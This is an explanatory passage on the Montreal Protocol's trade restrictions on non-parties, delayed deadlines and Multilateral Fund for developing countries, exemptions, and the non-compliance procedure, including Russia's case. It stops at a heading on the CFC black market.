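Under the 1987 text in UNEP's *Article 4*, each party had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties by 1 January 1990, one year after the treaty entered into force. From 1 January 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export these chemicals to non-parties, but industrial countries still could.

From 1993, industrial countries could instead no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating their consumption. Suppose a country with a consumption limit of 70 tonnes made 100 and sold 30 to a non-party. Before 1993, its consumption counted as 70 tonnes. From 1993, it counted as 100, so the country had to give up the exports or supply its own users with 30 tonnes less. The drafters probably wrote a separate rule for developing countries because those countries' limits would not start for ten years, and changing the calculation would not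 have restrained them.

In London in 1990, the parties replaced this arrangement with an export ban for all parties. They also extended the bans to other chemicals as they added them to the treaty.

| Chemicals | Imports from non-parties banned | Exports to non-parties banned |
|---|---|---|
| Original CFCs and halons | January 1990 | January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | August 1993 | August 1993 |
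| HBFCs | June 1995 | June 1995 |
| Methyl bromide | within a year of the 1997 amendment taking effect | the same |
| HCFCs | January 2004 | January 2004 |

The current text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, also bans trade in HFCs with non-parties once the relevant paragraph enters into force. For each chemical, it defines a non-party as a state that has not accepted the controls on that chemical. In September 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment. A country that had ratified only the original treaty could therefore buy CFC-11 from the other parties but could not buy carbon tetrachloride from those that had accepted the London Amendment. This gave governments a reason to ratify the amendments.

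The parties also promised to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-parties, and to give no new subsidies, loans or insurance for exports of equipment that would help non-parties produce the chemicals. Equipment for recycling or destroying CFCs, or for developing substitutes, was exempt.

Under an exception in Article 4, non-parties can keep trading if they report their data and a meeting of the parties finds that they fully comply with the controls. The 1987 exception covered only imports from such countries, but the parties later extended it to exports. The Ozone Secretariat lists a decision from the parties' fourth meeting, in 1992, that applied the exception to Colombia.

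### Refrigerators and circuit boards

A ban on the chemicals alone would have left an obvious gap, because an outsider could have put its CFCs into refrigerators and exported those. The treaty therefore told the parties to list products that contained CFCs or halons. The list took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected to it had a year to ban imports of these products from non-parties. It covered six categories:

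- air conditioners in cars and trucks
- refrigerators, air conditioners and heat pumps for homes and businesses
- aerosols, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- prepolymers, which are ingredients for making foam

The parties did not draw up such lists for the chemicals they added later. Those chemicals would have been phased out before a product ban could start, and by then the main producers had joined.

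The drafters also considered a much broader ban, on products that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. It could have covered anything from electronics cleaned with CFC-113 to flash-frozen food. The treaty gave the parties five years to decide whether such a ban was feasible. In 1993 TEAP, the treaty's technology panel, reported that inspectors could not detect traces of CFCs in electronics and could detect them in some other products only at great expense. It concluded that the cost of testing would far outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer. The parties dropped the plan at their meeting in Bangkok that year, although the treaty still allows them to revive it. By then, electronics exporters had faced a possible ban for six years.

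### How a trade ban changes the decision to join

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) called the trade restrictions the treaty's main incentive for countries to join and comply. A simple example with invented numbers shows how the restrictions can work.

Ten identical countries each decide whether to join a treaty and cut their emissions. Joining costs a country 3 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Without a trade ban, joining therefore leaves a country 2 worse off, whatever the others do, so nobody joins and every country ends up with 0. If all ten joined, each would have 10 − 3 = 7.

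Now suppose that members and outsiders stop trading, and that each lost trading partner costs a country 0.4. If *m* of the other nine countries have joined, a country that also joins keeps its trade with those *m* members and loses its trade with the 9 − *m* outsiders. Its gain from joining, compared with staying out, is

1 − 3 + 0.4*m* − 0.4(9 − *m*) = 0.8*m* − 5.6

| Other countries that have joined (*m*) | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Gain from joining |
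|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.6 | 0 | −5.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 7 | 5.4 | 1.6 |

With seven other members, it makes no difference whether the country joins, and with eight or nine, it does better by joining. The game now has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no country can do better by changing only its own decision. In one, every country joins and gets 7, and a country that left would get 5.4. In the other, no country joins and each gets 0.

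The trade ban makes the treaty harder to start, because the first country to join loses 5.6 instead of 2. Once enough countries have joined, each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this as a tipping point, with each ratification shrinking the market open to outsiders until countries had little choice but to join.

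### Why the treaty needed a minimum number of ratifications

A treaty can avoid the bad equilibrium by taking effect only after enough countries have ratified it. If the threshold in the example is eight, a government risks nothing by ratifying early, because it makes no cuts and loses no trade until seven others have ratified. Once the treaty is in force, the remaining countries do better by joining.

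The threshold must be high enough that outsiders gain by joining once it is met. If it were six, the treaty could stay at six members. Each member would get 1.4, which is better than the 0 it would get if it left and the treaty collapsed. Each outsider would get 3.6 and only 2.8 if it joined, so it would stay out.

Without the trade ban, a threshold cannot get every country to join. A treaty could in principle require every affected country to ratify, so that any refusal would wreck it, but the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate experts, considers this threat not credible in the vast majority of cases. In the example with no trade ban, seven willing countries could each get 7 − 3 = 4 by going ahead without an eighth, so they would be foolish to abandon the treaty because the eighth had refused.

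The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by a minimum number of countries that together accounted for a minimum share of world consumption. The consumption requirement made sense because a country outside the treaty loses more when more of the world market is closed to it. When the import ban began in 1990, treaty members already made up most of that market.

### Did the bans bring countries in?

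South Korea is the best-known case. Its production of ozone-depleting substances rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. By early estimates, giving up the chemicals would cost far more than South Korea could expect from the Multilateral Fund, through which rich parties help developing ones comply. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the Protocol's trade restrictions could have closed the American and European markets to them. South Korea joined the Protocol in 1992.

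The timing fits this explanation. South Korea still imported about half of its supply in 1990, and if it had stayed outside the treaty, no party could have sold it any of the original CFCs or halons from January 1993. The Fund is also a weaker explanation here than elsewhere, because South Korea agreed not to draw on it, though it accepted that condition only in 1994 and may have hoped for money when it joined. OECD lists other motives, including public concern about the ozone layer, the ten-year delay for developing countries and signals from multinational companies that CFCs had no future. If the danger to electronics exports was decisive, South Korea joined to avoid a ban that the parties abandoned as impractical a year later.

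Trade restrictions alone were not enough to bring in China and India. Both had enough customers at home to support their own CFC industries, and both said they would join only if they received adequate funding. In the example, if such a country loses only 0.1 for each lost trading partner, joining yields 1 − 3 + 0.1 × 9 = −1.1 even when all nine others are members. A payment of more than 1.1 would make it worth joining, and the other nine could easily afford this because its cuts would bring them a combined benefit of 9. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) likewise credits the Fund with attracting China.

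China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while the Chinese companies that had switched to CFC-free technology increased theirs. The ban on products containing CFCs had not yet started, so it cannot have caused the fall directly. Foreign buyers may have preferred CFC-free models, or importers may have been preparing for the ban.

Few developing countries joined before the London meeting of 1990, and many joined soon afterwards. The timing does not show whether the bans or the money persuaded them, because in London the parties both created the Fund and extended the export ban to all members. OECD concludes that nobody can separate the two effects, but it suggests a plausible sequence in which the Fund brought in China and India, leaving outsiders such a small market that almost every other country had to join. Ratification became universal in 2009, according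 to Rooper's *An International Climate Success Story* (2024).

Many commentators give the trade provisions much of the credit, but they often rely on the same evidence. The most detailed early study, a 1996 book by Duncan Brack, concluded that the provisions had helped significantly to attract members, according to the summary by its publisher, Routledge (1996). OECD took its account of South Korea's accession largely from Brack, so the two sources are not independent.

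Statistical studies have approached the question less directly. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, modeled ratification as a game in which each government decides every year whether to join, and used ratification dates to estimate whether one country's membership sped up or delayed another's. A tipping point would require ratifications to encourage each other, but a trade ban is only one reason they might. Each new member also enlarged the market for substitutes, which could have made them cheaper for everyone.

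*Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries that liberalised their trade ratified the Protocol's amendments faster. This supports the general idea of linking trade to environmental treaties, but it is weak evidence about Article 4, because governments that open their markets may also be more willing to sign treaties of any kind.

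There is therefore a good case that the bans mattered to countries that depended on exports or on imported CFCs, but a poor one that they mattered to large countries that could supply themselves. The OECD also found very few documented cases of companies moving production to non-parties. The bans were meant to prevent such moves, but everything else that brought countries into the treaty also helped prevent them, so their rarity can't be credited to the bans alone.

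### What makes the threat credible

A trade ban hurts both sides, so an outsider may doubt that members will enforce it. Barrett argues that members of the Protocol would have gained from enforcing the ban because it prevented leakage. In the example, a member that enforces the ban loses 0.4 for each outsider. If the member would lose 0.5 from open trade with an outsider, through lost business and extra ozone damage, it does better by enforcing the ban. The lost business matters most here. Chemical companies that had to close their own CFC plants had a strong reason to demand that their governments keep out cheap foreign CFCs.

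The import ban took effect in January 1990, and South Korea was still outside the treaty two years later. Barrett's further claim that the restrictions "have not been imposed" because the threat was enough is therefore too strong, though no major producer stayed outside long enough to feel their full effect.

A threat to restrict trade is weak if the treaty has few members, because outsiders can trade with one another. Even a larger group can put little pressure on a country with a big enough home market. Members may also hesitate to carry out the threat if they depend on the outsider's goods, and Barrett notes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. An outsider that thinks the treaty is unfair may retaliate and start a trade war.

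Customs officers must also be able to recognise the banned goods. They could easily identify a cylinder of CFC-12 or a refrigerator, but they couldn't tell whether a circuit board had been cleaned with CFC-113. Writers who want to model climate policy on the Protocol disagree about how far these conditions hold elsewhere. Rooper, who favours fees on carbon-intensive imports, thinks an outright ban on trade with non-members is no longer practical. Barrett, in *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, still recommends tying countries' obligations to trade access, within agreements that each cover a single industry.

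### Compatibility with world trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), forbids most bans on imports and exports. It also requires each member to treat a product the same way regardless of which member it comes from. A party that bought CFCs from France but refused identical CFCs from a WTO member outside the Protocol would appear to break both rules.

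The defence would rest on the exceptions in GATT's Article XX. One allows measures "necessary" to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Another allows measures to conserve an exhaustible natural resource, if the country also restricts its own production or consumption. Neither kind of measure may discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protection for local companies.

The Protocol fits the exception for natural resources well, because its members were phasing out the same chemicals at home. The exemption for non-parties that comply also helps, since a country loses its trade for failing to control the chemicals and not simply for refusing to sign. The requirement that a measure be "necessary" is harder to meet. Earlier trade panels had asked whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available, and a complainant could have argued that paying countries to join was one.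 The abandoned ban on products made with CFCs would have been harder still to defend, because it would have treated two identical circuit boards differently depending on how the factory had cleaned them.

No country had tested these arguments by 1997, when the OECD reviewed them. A WTO committee had suggested the year before that countries belonging to both the WTO and an environmental treaty should first try to settle such disputes under the treaty. Mexico objected even to that, and the advice would not have covered the most likely complainant, a country outside the Protocol. By then only 24 countries remained outside, with about 120 million people and no significant producer or consumer of the chemicals. Few countries therefore had a reason to complain, so the lack of a complaint does not settle the legal question.

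### The objection that the bans coerce poorer states

Industrial countries, which had used most of the CFCs and released most of the chlorine, wrote a treaty that threatened to cut off supplies and export markets for poorer countries that did not sign. Barrett asks more generally who should decide what a country ought to do and what punishment it deserves for refusing. He thinks using trade restrictions to enforce an unfair agreement would be illegitimate.

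One reply is that CFCs from a non-party would have harmed everyone, including other poor countries, so the treaty was not a purely private arrangement among rich ones. The bans also applied to rich countries outside the treaty, and developing countries that joined received ten extra years to comply. From 1990 they could also draw on the Multilateral Fund, and votes on new timetables required a separate majority of developing countries.

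These answers are much stronger for the treaty as amended in London than for the original. The import ban started in January 1990, but the parties did not agree on the Fund until that June. The exception for complying non-parties was also less generous to poor countries than it looks. If read literally, it required them to meet the main timetable, without the ten-year delay they would have received as members.

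By 1997, some developing countries wanted stricter trade rules. African governments proposed controls on exports of products such as used refrigerators. These products were prolonging their countries' dependence on CFCs and would make converting to alternatives more expensive later. The parties agreed only to recommend such controls.

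## Delayed deadlines and funding for developing countries

*Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) reports that factories in industrial countries made roughly 95 per cent of the world's CFCs in 1986. Developing countries had done little of the damage, but their growing demand for refrigerators could eventually have cancelled out the cuts made elsewhere. The 1987 treaty gave them later deadlines, and in 1990 the parties added funding to help them comply.

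### The ten-year delay

The 1987 text of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* let any developing country delay each deadline by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs" if it consumed less than 0.3 kg of the controlled substances per person per year, weighted by ozone depletion potential. Its consumption could grow in the meantime, as long as it stayed under that limit.

Although that ceiling was low per person, it would have allowed populous countries to use large amounts. China and India together had about two billion people in 1990, so they could have used some 600,000 ODP-tonnes a year. By comparison, refrigeration worldwide used about 480,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances in 1990.

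The London decisions gave developing countries until 2010 to phase out CFCs, ten years after the industrial countries' deadline. When the industrial countries later moved their own deadline from 2000 to 1996, the 2010 date stayed the same, so the delay grew to fourteen years. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, such later changes applied to developing countries only after a separate review.

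As a side effect of the delay, CFC output rose in the nine developing countries that already had plants in 1986, while production in industrial countries fell. By the late 1990s, the owners of these plants had to be persuaded to close them.

### Why China and India wanted money as well

A delay postpones the cost of converting a factory but does not reduce it. That cost was the main reason developing countries hesitated to ratify, according to a law journal article, *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change*. China and India were in the strongest position to hold out because they could supply their own markets.

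Developing countries also worried about having to buy the substitutes, or the right to make them, from the companies that had sold them CFCs. The later experience of Indian producers suggests that the worry was reasonable. Several asked a multinational company for a licence to make HFCs. According to Seidel and colleagues, the company gave them a choice of paying an extremely high fee, becoming minority partners in a joint venture, or accepting limits on their exports. They turned down all three, although one Indian company eventually made HFC-134a anyway.

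In London the parties addressed both concerns. Industrial countries promised to transfer the best available substitutes and technology on fair and favourable terms, and agreed to a Multilateral Fund that would meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance. A negotiating draft published by the Ozone Secretariat specified that contributions had to be additional to other aid, which would stop donors from relabelling money they were already giving. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

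The promise of money was much firmer than the promise of technology, because a government can pay into a fund but usually cannot order a private company to license its patents cheaply. The Fund partly addressed this problem by treating patent fees and royalties as costs it could cover.

### Who pays and who decides

Industrial countries share the cost according to the UN scale of assessment, which divides the UN's own budget largely by the size of each economy. *The Montreal Protocol Partnerships 2005* (2005) reports that 49 countries contributed about $2 billion between 1991 and 2005. A donor can count some of its direct aid towards its share if that aid provides additional resources and pays only for agreed costs of compliance. It is less clear how binding the shares are, and EnviroNews Nigeria's *MOP35 parties adopt 1bn Multilateral Fund replenishment to implement Montreal Protocol* (2023)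 reported that some delegations questioned whether contributions were binding at all in the final hours of the 2023 budget talks.

The parties set the Fund's budget, normally for three years at a time. If they cannot reach consensus, the budget needs the same double majority as an adjustment, according to the Ozone Secretariat. An Executive Committee then decides which projects to pay for. It has seven members from each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other group. In institutions where votes depend on contributions, donors can outvote recipients.

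The committee meets twice a year in Montreal, and implementing agencies carry out the work on the ground. Under the terms of reference published by the Ozone Secretariat, the committee invited the World Bank to help manage the programme. The other long-standing implementing agencies are the UN's environment, development and industrial development bodies (UNEP, UNDP and UNIDO).

A project usually starts in a national ozone unit, a small government office that the Fund helps to pay for. By 2012, 143 countries had one, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012). The unit and an agency draw up a plan for cutting the country's use of a group of chemicals, and the agency submits it to the committee with a budget. Once the committee approves the money, the agency helps factories buy equipment and trains technicians and customs officers. The Fund can spend money in a country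 only if the government agrees. It pays for many plans in instalments that depend on results, and it also funds checks on the country's consumption.

Most projects are small. At one meeting the committee approved 43 UNIDO projects in 22 countries for $14 million, an average of about $330,000 each, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. One project converts a shrimp exporter's cold store in Ecuador, where about 75 similar plants could be converted the same way.

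### Incremental cost

An incremental cost is what a company spends to comply with the treaty beyond what it would have spent anyway. Under the official list, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the committee must subtract savings and avoid counting any item twice. For chemical producers, the list includes the costs of converting a plant, retiring it early, and building a new one to make a substitute. It also includes higher running costs, which the Fund covers only for a limited period. The committee takes foreign ownership into account because the Fund exists to help developing countries, not multinational companies.

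Suppose a refrigerator factory that uses 20 tonnes of CFCs a year switches to HFC-134a. Seidel and colleagues put the price of CFCs in the 1980s at about $3.30 a kilogram in 2015 dollars, and the price of HFC-134a in 2015 at about $7.00. The other numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $900,000 |
| Part of the equipment that only adds capacity | −$150,000 |
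| Dearer refrigerant: 20,000 kg × $3.70 × 2 years | +$148,000 |
| Lower maintenance costs over 2 years | −$40,000 |
| Incremental cost | $858,000 |
| Grant if foreigners own 25 per cent of the factory | $643,500 |

The word "agreed" in the treaty matters because the owner and donors can dispute every item in a conversion budget. For example, the owner has a reason to call new capacity necessary for the conversion, while a donor may have a reason to argue that it is an improvement the owner wanted anyway.

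### Paying producers to close

Converting refrigerator factories would not by itself have stopped Chinese and Indian plants from making CFCs for remaining buyers, so the Fund's committee also paid governments to end production. In 1999 it approved $150 million to close China's CFC plants, and a year later it approved $82 million to close India's. Together the two countries received more than four-fifths of the $275 million that the Fund approved for ending CFC production in five countries by 2010.

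These agreements worked differently from an ordinary factory grant. The committee estimated what producers would lose by closing early, including future profits. It considered how much of their capacity they used, how much they exported to industrial countries, and whether their plants could make something else. Once the committee had settled on a sum, the government could decide how to spend it as long as production fell on schedule.

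Compensation for closing an old business could help finance a new one. China used $17 million of its compensation to help Xi'an Jinzu Modern build a plant that could make 5,000 tonnes of HFC-134a a year with the company's own patents. The grant came to $3,400 per tonne of annual capacity. At the 2015 price of $7.00 a kilogram, a year's full output would bring in $35 million before costs, about twice the grant.

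Many people find it unfair that the largest polluters among the recipients got the largest payments. The prospect of compensation could also encourage a country to build more polluting factories during its ten-year delay. The Fund's rules limited this risk by restricting support for factories built after 1995.

The case for paying is that preventing a tonne of CFC production in China helps the ozone layer as much as preventing a tonne in a more deserving country. The price was also not high. The world market for CFCs was worth about $3 billion a year in the late 1980s, more than ten times what the Fund approved to end production in all five countries.

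### What the money achieved

From 1991 to 2025 donors pledged $5.14 billion, and the committee approved projects worth $4.49 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The Fund credits its projects with ending 510,094 ODP-tonnes of consumption and production.

Dividing the approved money by those tonnes gives a rough average of about $8,800 per ODP-tonne, or $8.80 a kilogram. The tonnage adds production to consumption, so a kilogram of CFC that a country both made and used could count twice, which makes the cost look too low. But some of the money went to HFC projects, which do not protect the ozone layer, and including it makes the cost look too high.

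The Fund also claims to have avoided greenhouse gas emissions at $0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, but this figure deserves more suspicion. The Fund estimates that developing countries avoided 51.1 billion tonnes of emissions between 1995 and 2021. At $0.07 each, these would cost about $3.6 billion, close to everything the Fund had spent. The calculation therefore seems to credit the Fund with every tonne avoided, including those that would have been avoided anyway because exporters needed CFC-free products to sell abroad. On the same page, the Fund equates the chemicals it phased out with only 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The smaller figure probably includes each eliminated tonne once, while the larger one includes it again every year.

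Even so, developing countries gave up CFCs, halons and the other substances the treaty listed early on, apart from exempted uses. By 2000 the treaty had 170 parties (DeSombre, 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*). The Fund was not the only reason for these results, but China and India probably would not have joined without it.

Countries that consume little of the controlled substances have received about $350 million, or 9 per cent of the money approved for individual countries. Some of their costs don't depend on how much they consume, because even a small island state needs a licensing system, trained customs officers and someone to report its data. At the July 2026 talks in Bangkok, Cuba argued that the money for such fixed costs was already too low. According to *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens, 2026), the treaty's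 technology panel (TEAP) confirmed that its estimates for these countries left little room for anything beyond fixed and training costs.

### Factories that had to convert twice

In the 1990s many factories in developing countries replaced CFCs with HCFCs, often with the Fund's help. When the parties brought the HCFC phase-out forward in 2007, the same factories needed new equipment again.

The committee had anticipated this problem, and its policy was to avoid paying for two conversions. India's agreement of 2000 ruled out further money for closing any CFC plant that switched to HCFCs, even if the treaty later changed. But when the parties sped up the HCFC phase-out, they also told the committee to revise its rules on second conversions. Donors could reasonably say that they had already paid, while recipients could reply that the parties had changed the deadline after factory owners had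 chosen HCFCs.

By 2015 the committee had argued for years without agreeing on general rules for HCFC producers. It still approved $385 million over 17 years to end HCFC production in China. China made about 92 per cent of the treaty-covered HCFCs produced in developing countries, so waiting for the rules would have delayed nearly the whole phase-out.

The best defence of the HCFC projects is that factories in the early 1990s often had no better choice. HFC-134a went into commercial production only in 1990, and waiting for it meant using CFCs for longer, which damage ozone far more per kilogram than HCFCs do. This defence is weaker for the later projects, because hydrocarbon refrigerators already dominated the German market by 1996. HFC-134a was not a permanent answer either, and the Fund now pays countries to use less of it to protect the climate.

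### A smaller budget for 2027–2029

The last three budgets differ mainly in how much unspent money they include.

| Period | Total (US$ million) | New contributions | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | 540 | 475 | 65 |
| 2024–2026 | 965 | about half | about half |
| 2027–2029 | 695 | 360 | 335 |

The figures for 2021–2023 come from IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022). The pandemic delayed the budget for those years until July 2022, more than halfway through the period it covered, and also held up projects. Much of the money therefore moved into the next period, so that period's record $965 million included less new money than the total suggests.

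In Kigali in November 2026 the parties cut the total by 28 per cent, to $695 million. New contributions fell by roughly a quarter, from about $480 million to $360 million. The Ozone Secretariat called the result "adequate", but TEAP's revised estimate of need was $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had recommended a budget close to the previous $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

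Donors had objected in Bangkok that July. Australia and the United States said that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates led to large carryovers. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted TEAP to base its figures on what countries actually consumed, which is often less than the treaty allows them. TEAP also admitted that it had been optimistic in assuming that 19 developing countries would soon ratify the Kigali Amendment. China, Indonesia and others wanted the budget to match TEAP's estimate. Donor governments were also short of money, which gave them a reason to prefer the lower figures whether or not the method was sound.

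By 2025 the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion, almost $600 million less than the committee had approved. Part of that gap is deliberate, because the Fund pays in instalments so that it can withhold money from a country that misses its targets. But unspent money also lends some support to the donors' case for giving less, even when the pandemic, rather than the recipients, caused the delay.

Spending has since picked up. In mid-2026 the committee approved projects worth $111.3 million at a single meeting, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). It also approved schemes in four countries that lend money for energy-efficient equipment and use the repayments to finance further projects. Six meetings at $111.3 million each would cost about $670 million, so the new budget can roughly sustain the current pace. But it leaves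 little for the increase that TEAP expected before 2030, when developing countries must give up almost all their remaining HCFCs.

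## Exemptions, non-compliance and smuggling

After 1 January 1996, industrial countries could no longer make or import new CFCs for most uses within their own borders. The parties granted exemptions to users who had no alternative, and a committee negotiated with Russia, which could not meet the deadline. Smugglers supplied CFC-12 to American car owners whose air conditioners still needed it.

### Inhalers and fumigants

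A country that wants to keep using a chemical after its phase-out date must ask the parties for a fixed amount. For CFCs, the use has to be "essential", meaning that health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and that there is no feasible alternative acceptable for health and the environment. The main example was the asthma inhaler, which used CFCs to propel the drug into the lungs. Werksman noted in *Compliance and Transition* (1996) that the parties at first granted such exemptions reluctantly and case by case.

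Drug companies then developed inhalers that used HFCs, and regulators withdrew the old ones once patients had replacements. The United States ended sales of CFC inhalers for albuterol, a very common asthma drug, at the end of 2008. But HFCs warm the climate, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates were discussing inhalers again in July 2026, this time ones with less harmful propellants.

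Methyl bromide, a fumigant for soil and crops, has a different test, which allows exemptions on commercial grounds. Under the rule quoted in EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use is "critical" if going without the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" and growers have no feasible alternative suited to their crops.

Industrial countries were due to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, but in 2003 thirteen countries applied for exemptions. The United States asked for 39 per cent of its 1991 level, which would have reversed part of the phase-out, since the schedule had already cut it to 30 per cent for 2003 and 2004. The parties could not agree at their regular meeting that year, so they held a special one in March 2004. UNEP records two rounds of informal preparatory talks that month. The parties eventually approved 37 per cent for the United States.

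| Year | US request (% of 1991 level) | Amount approved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 37 |
| 2007 | 29 | 26 |
| 2009 | 19.5 | 16.7 |
| 2011 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| 2013 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The EPA allowed American users 4,813.5 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2008, of which a little over 3,000 came from new production and imports, according to PCT's *EPA authorizes critical uses of methyl bromide for 2008*. That new supply was about 12 per cent of the 1991 level, which implies that the 2005 exemption was more than 9,000 tonnes.

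The parties granted the United States about 90 per cent of the methyl bromide it requested, according to EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*, probably partly because the rule lets the applying government judge whether a use is critical. But the requests shrank every year, and the approved amount fell by 94 per cent between 2005 and 2013. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* shows that the country still had an exemption for 2016, eleven years after the original deadline.

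Exemptions for inhalers were easier to settle than those for methyl bromide because a few companies could solve the technical problem for all their customers. Companies selling new inhalers also gained when the old ones disappeared. Farmers had no such reason to welcome the end of methyl bromide. Whether an alternative works depends on the soil, the pest and the crop, so each exemption request raised a new argument. Farmers also competed with growers in developing countries, who could use the chemical until 2015.

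### How the non-compliance procedure works

The 1987 treaty did not settle how to deal with countries that broke its limits. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, traces the delay to the last days of the Montreal talks, when the United States proposed a detailed procedure and some Europeans suspected the proposal was a tactic to clutter the agenda. The parties adopted an interim procedure in 1990 and the final one in 1992. By then the Americans were less keen on a strict procedure, because they might have been found in breach over their payments to the Multilateral Fund.

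A case goes through four steps:

1. A party reports another party or itself, or the Secretariat reports a party. The Secretariat has been very reluctant to do so, and environmental groups have no right to bring a case.
2. The Implementation Committee questions the government concerned. Ten parties sit on the Committee, and they elect no judges: the members represent their governments. A country involved in a case cannot help to write the recommendation.
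3. The government submits a plan for returning to compliance. The Committee can send it back for more detail and review progress later.
4. The Committee makes a recommendation, and the full meeting of the parties decides.

The parties have agreed on a list of possible responses to non-compliance. They can offer money, technology, training or help with collecting data. They can also issue a caution or suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade in controlled substances and to receive funding.

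In its first years the Committee mostly pressed countries for missing data. In 1993 it invited nine countries to explain why they had not reported their baseline figures. Six attended, and five countries brought the figures or sent them shortly before the meeting. Mauritania still had not reported when the Committee recommended removing its Article 5 status, which would have ended its access to the Fund. Mauritania then sent the data within days.

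### Russia misses the deadline

The Soviet Union joined the Protocol in 1988 as an industrial country, with no extra time and no right to aid. In 1990 it made 125,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, 110,000 of them in Russia. In October 1994 Russia warned the other parties that it might not meet the 1996 deadline, and in May 1995 it repeated the warning together with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine.

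Russia admitted that it had met the earlier limits only because its industry had collapsed. It asked for up to five more years, for money, and for no new restrictions on its exports. It argued that the Soviet Union, rather than Russia, had ratified the treaty, and that the Soviet collapse had made compliance impossible. The first argument was weak, because Russia had ratified the London Amendment. Werksman thinks the legal claims were mainly meant to win sympathy. Russia also owed the Multilateral Fund more than $54 million, and complained that it was now poorer than many of the countries it was supposed to help.

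The five governments had wanted the full meeting of the parties to grant them a delay. Instead, the Committee treated their statement as a report of their own non-compliance and considered each country separately. Poland and Bulgaria seemed able to comply in 1996. Belarus and Ukraine, which made none of the chemicals, agreed to stop exporting them. Russia would not accept the Committee's terms on trade and monitoring.

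TEAP, the treaty's technology panel, pointed out that doing nothing might speed up the phase-out by forcing Russian companies that depended on the chemicals to close. But it warned that thousands of people would lose their jobs, and the parties had always treated countries in difficulty more generously than that.

In Vienna in December 1995, the parties refused a formal extension but accepted that Russia's phase-out would be gradual. They allowed Russia to keep exporting the gas to industrial countries of the former Soviet Union, as long as nobody resold it elsewhere. This implied a ban on some other exports, but it was unclear from the text whether Russia could still supply developing countries. Some governments that wanted a stricter ban had producers competing with Russia's for the same customers.

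Russia objected and demanded a vote. The Secretariat replied that, by the parties' usual practice, a single objection did not prevent consensus. The decision passed. Russia complained that the parties had gone straight to the harshest response, but within months it reported that it was restricting exports.

Since Russia could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, the money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects. The first grant, of $8.6 million, paid for replacing CFCs in aerosols with hydrocarbons, which would remove about a tenth of the country's 1992 CFC consumption. The Russian companies involved were to add $5.6 million. The GEF released money in stages and consulted the Committee before approving more.

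Closing the chemical plants required a separate programme, which the World Bank ran with money from the GEF and a group of donor governments. Russia stopped producing CFCs and halons in December 2000. It took almost exactly the five extra years it had requested, but it had to report on its progress and limit its exports in the meantime.

### What Victor concluded

Victor finished his study in May 1996, when the Russian case had only begun. He found that the Committee was most useful when it dealt with particular countries, and that it worked with them to solve problems instead of assigning blame. Questioning alone changed a government's behaviour only when compliance was fairly easy. For developing countries that lacked the means to collect data, grants from the Multilateral Fund mattered much more than questioning.

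Victor also concluded that friendly questioning worked better with a threat behind it, as Mauritania's quick reply suggests. But he thought the parties should use threats sparingly, since poor countries had joined partly for the money and might leave without it. He saw no sign that the official list of penalties had influenced anyone. Patrick Széll, who chaired the group that drafted the procedure, believed that strict limits had made governments unwilling to accept strict supervision, and Victor agreed. Countries unsure of meeting their targets did not want a powerful committee judging them.

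Victor also noted that the Committee checked whether countries had submitted their figures but had so far made little effort to verify them. He did not think data quality had caused much trouble yet, although many observers privately doubted Russia's figures and nobody could check them independently. The same reliance on governments' own reports later helped illegal CFC-11 production in China go unnoticed for years.

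The parties still use the procedure regularly. In November 2025 they adopted nine decisions that the Committee had proposed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

### The black market in CFCs

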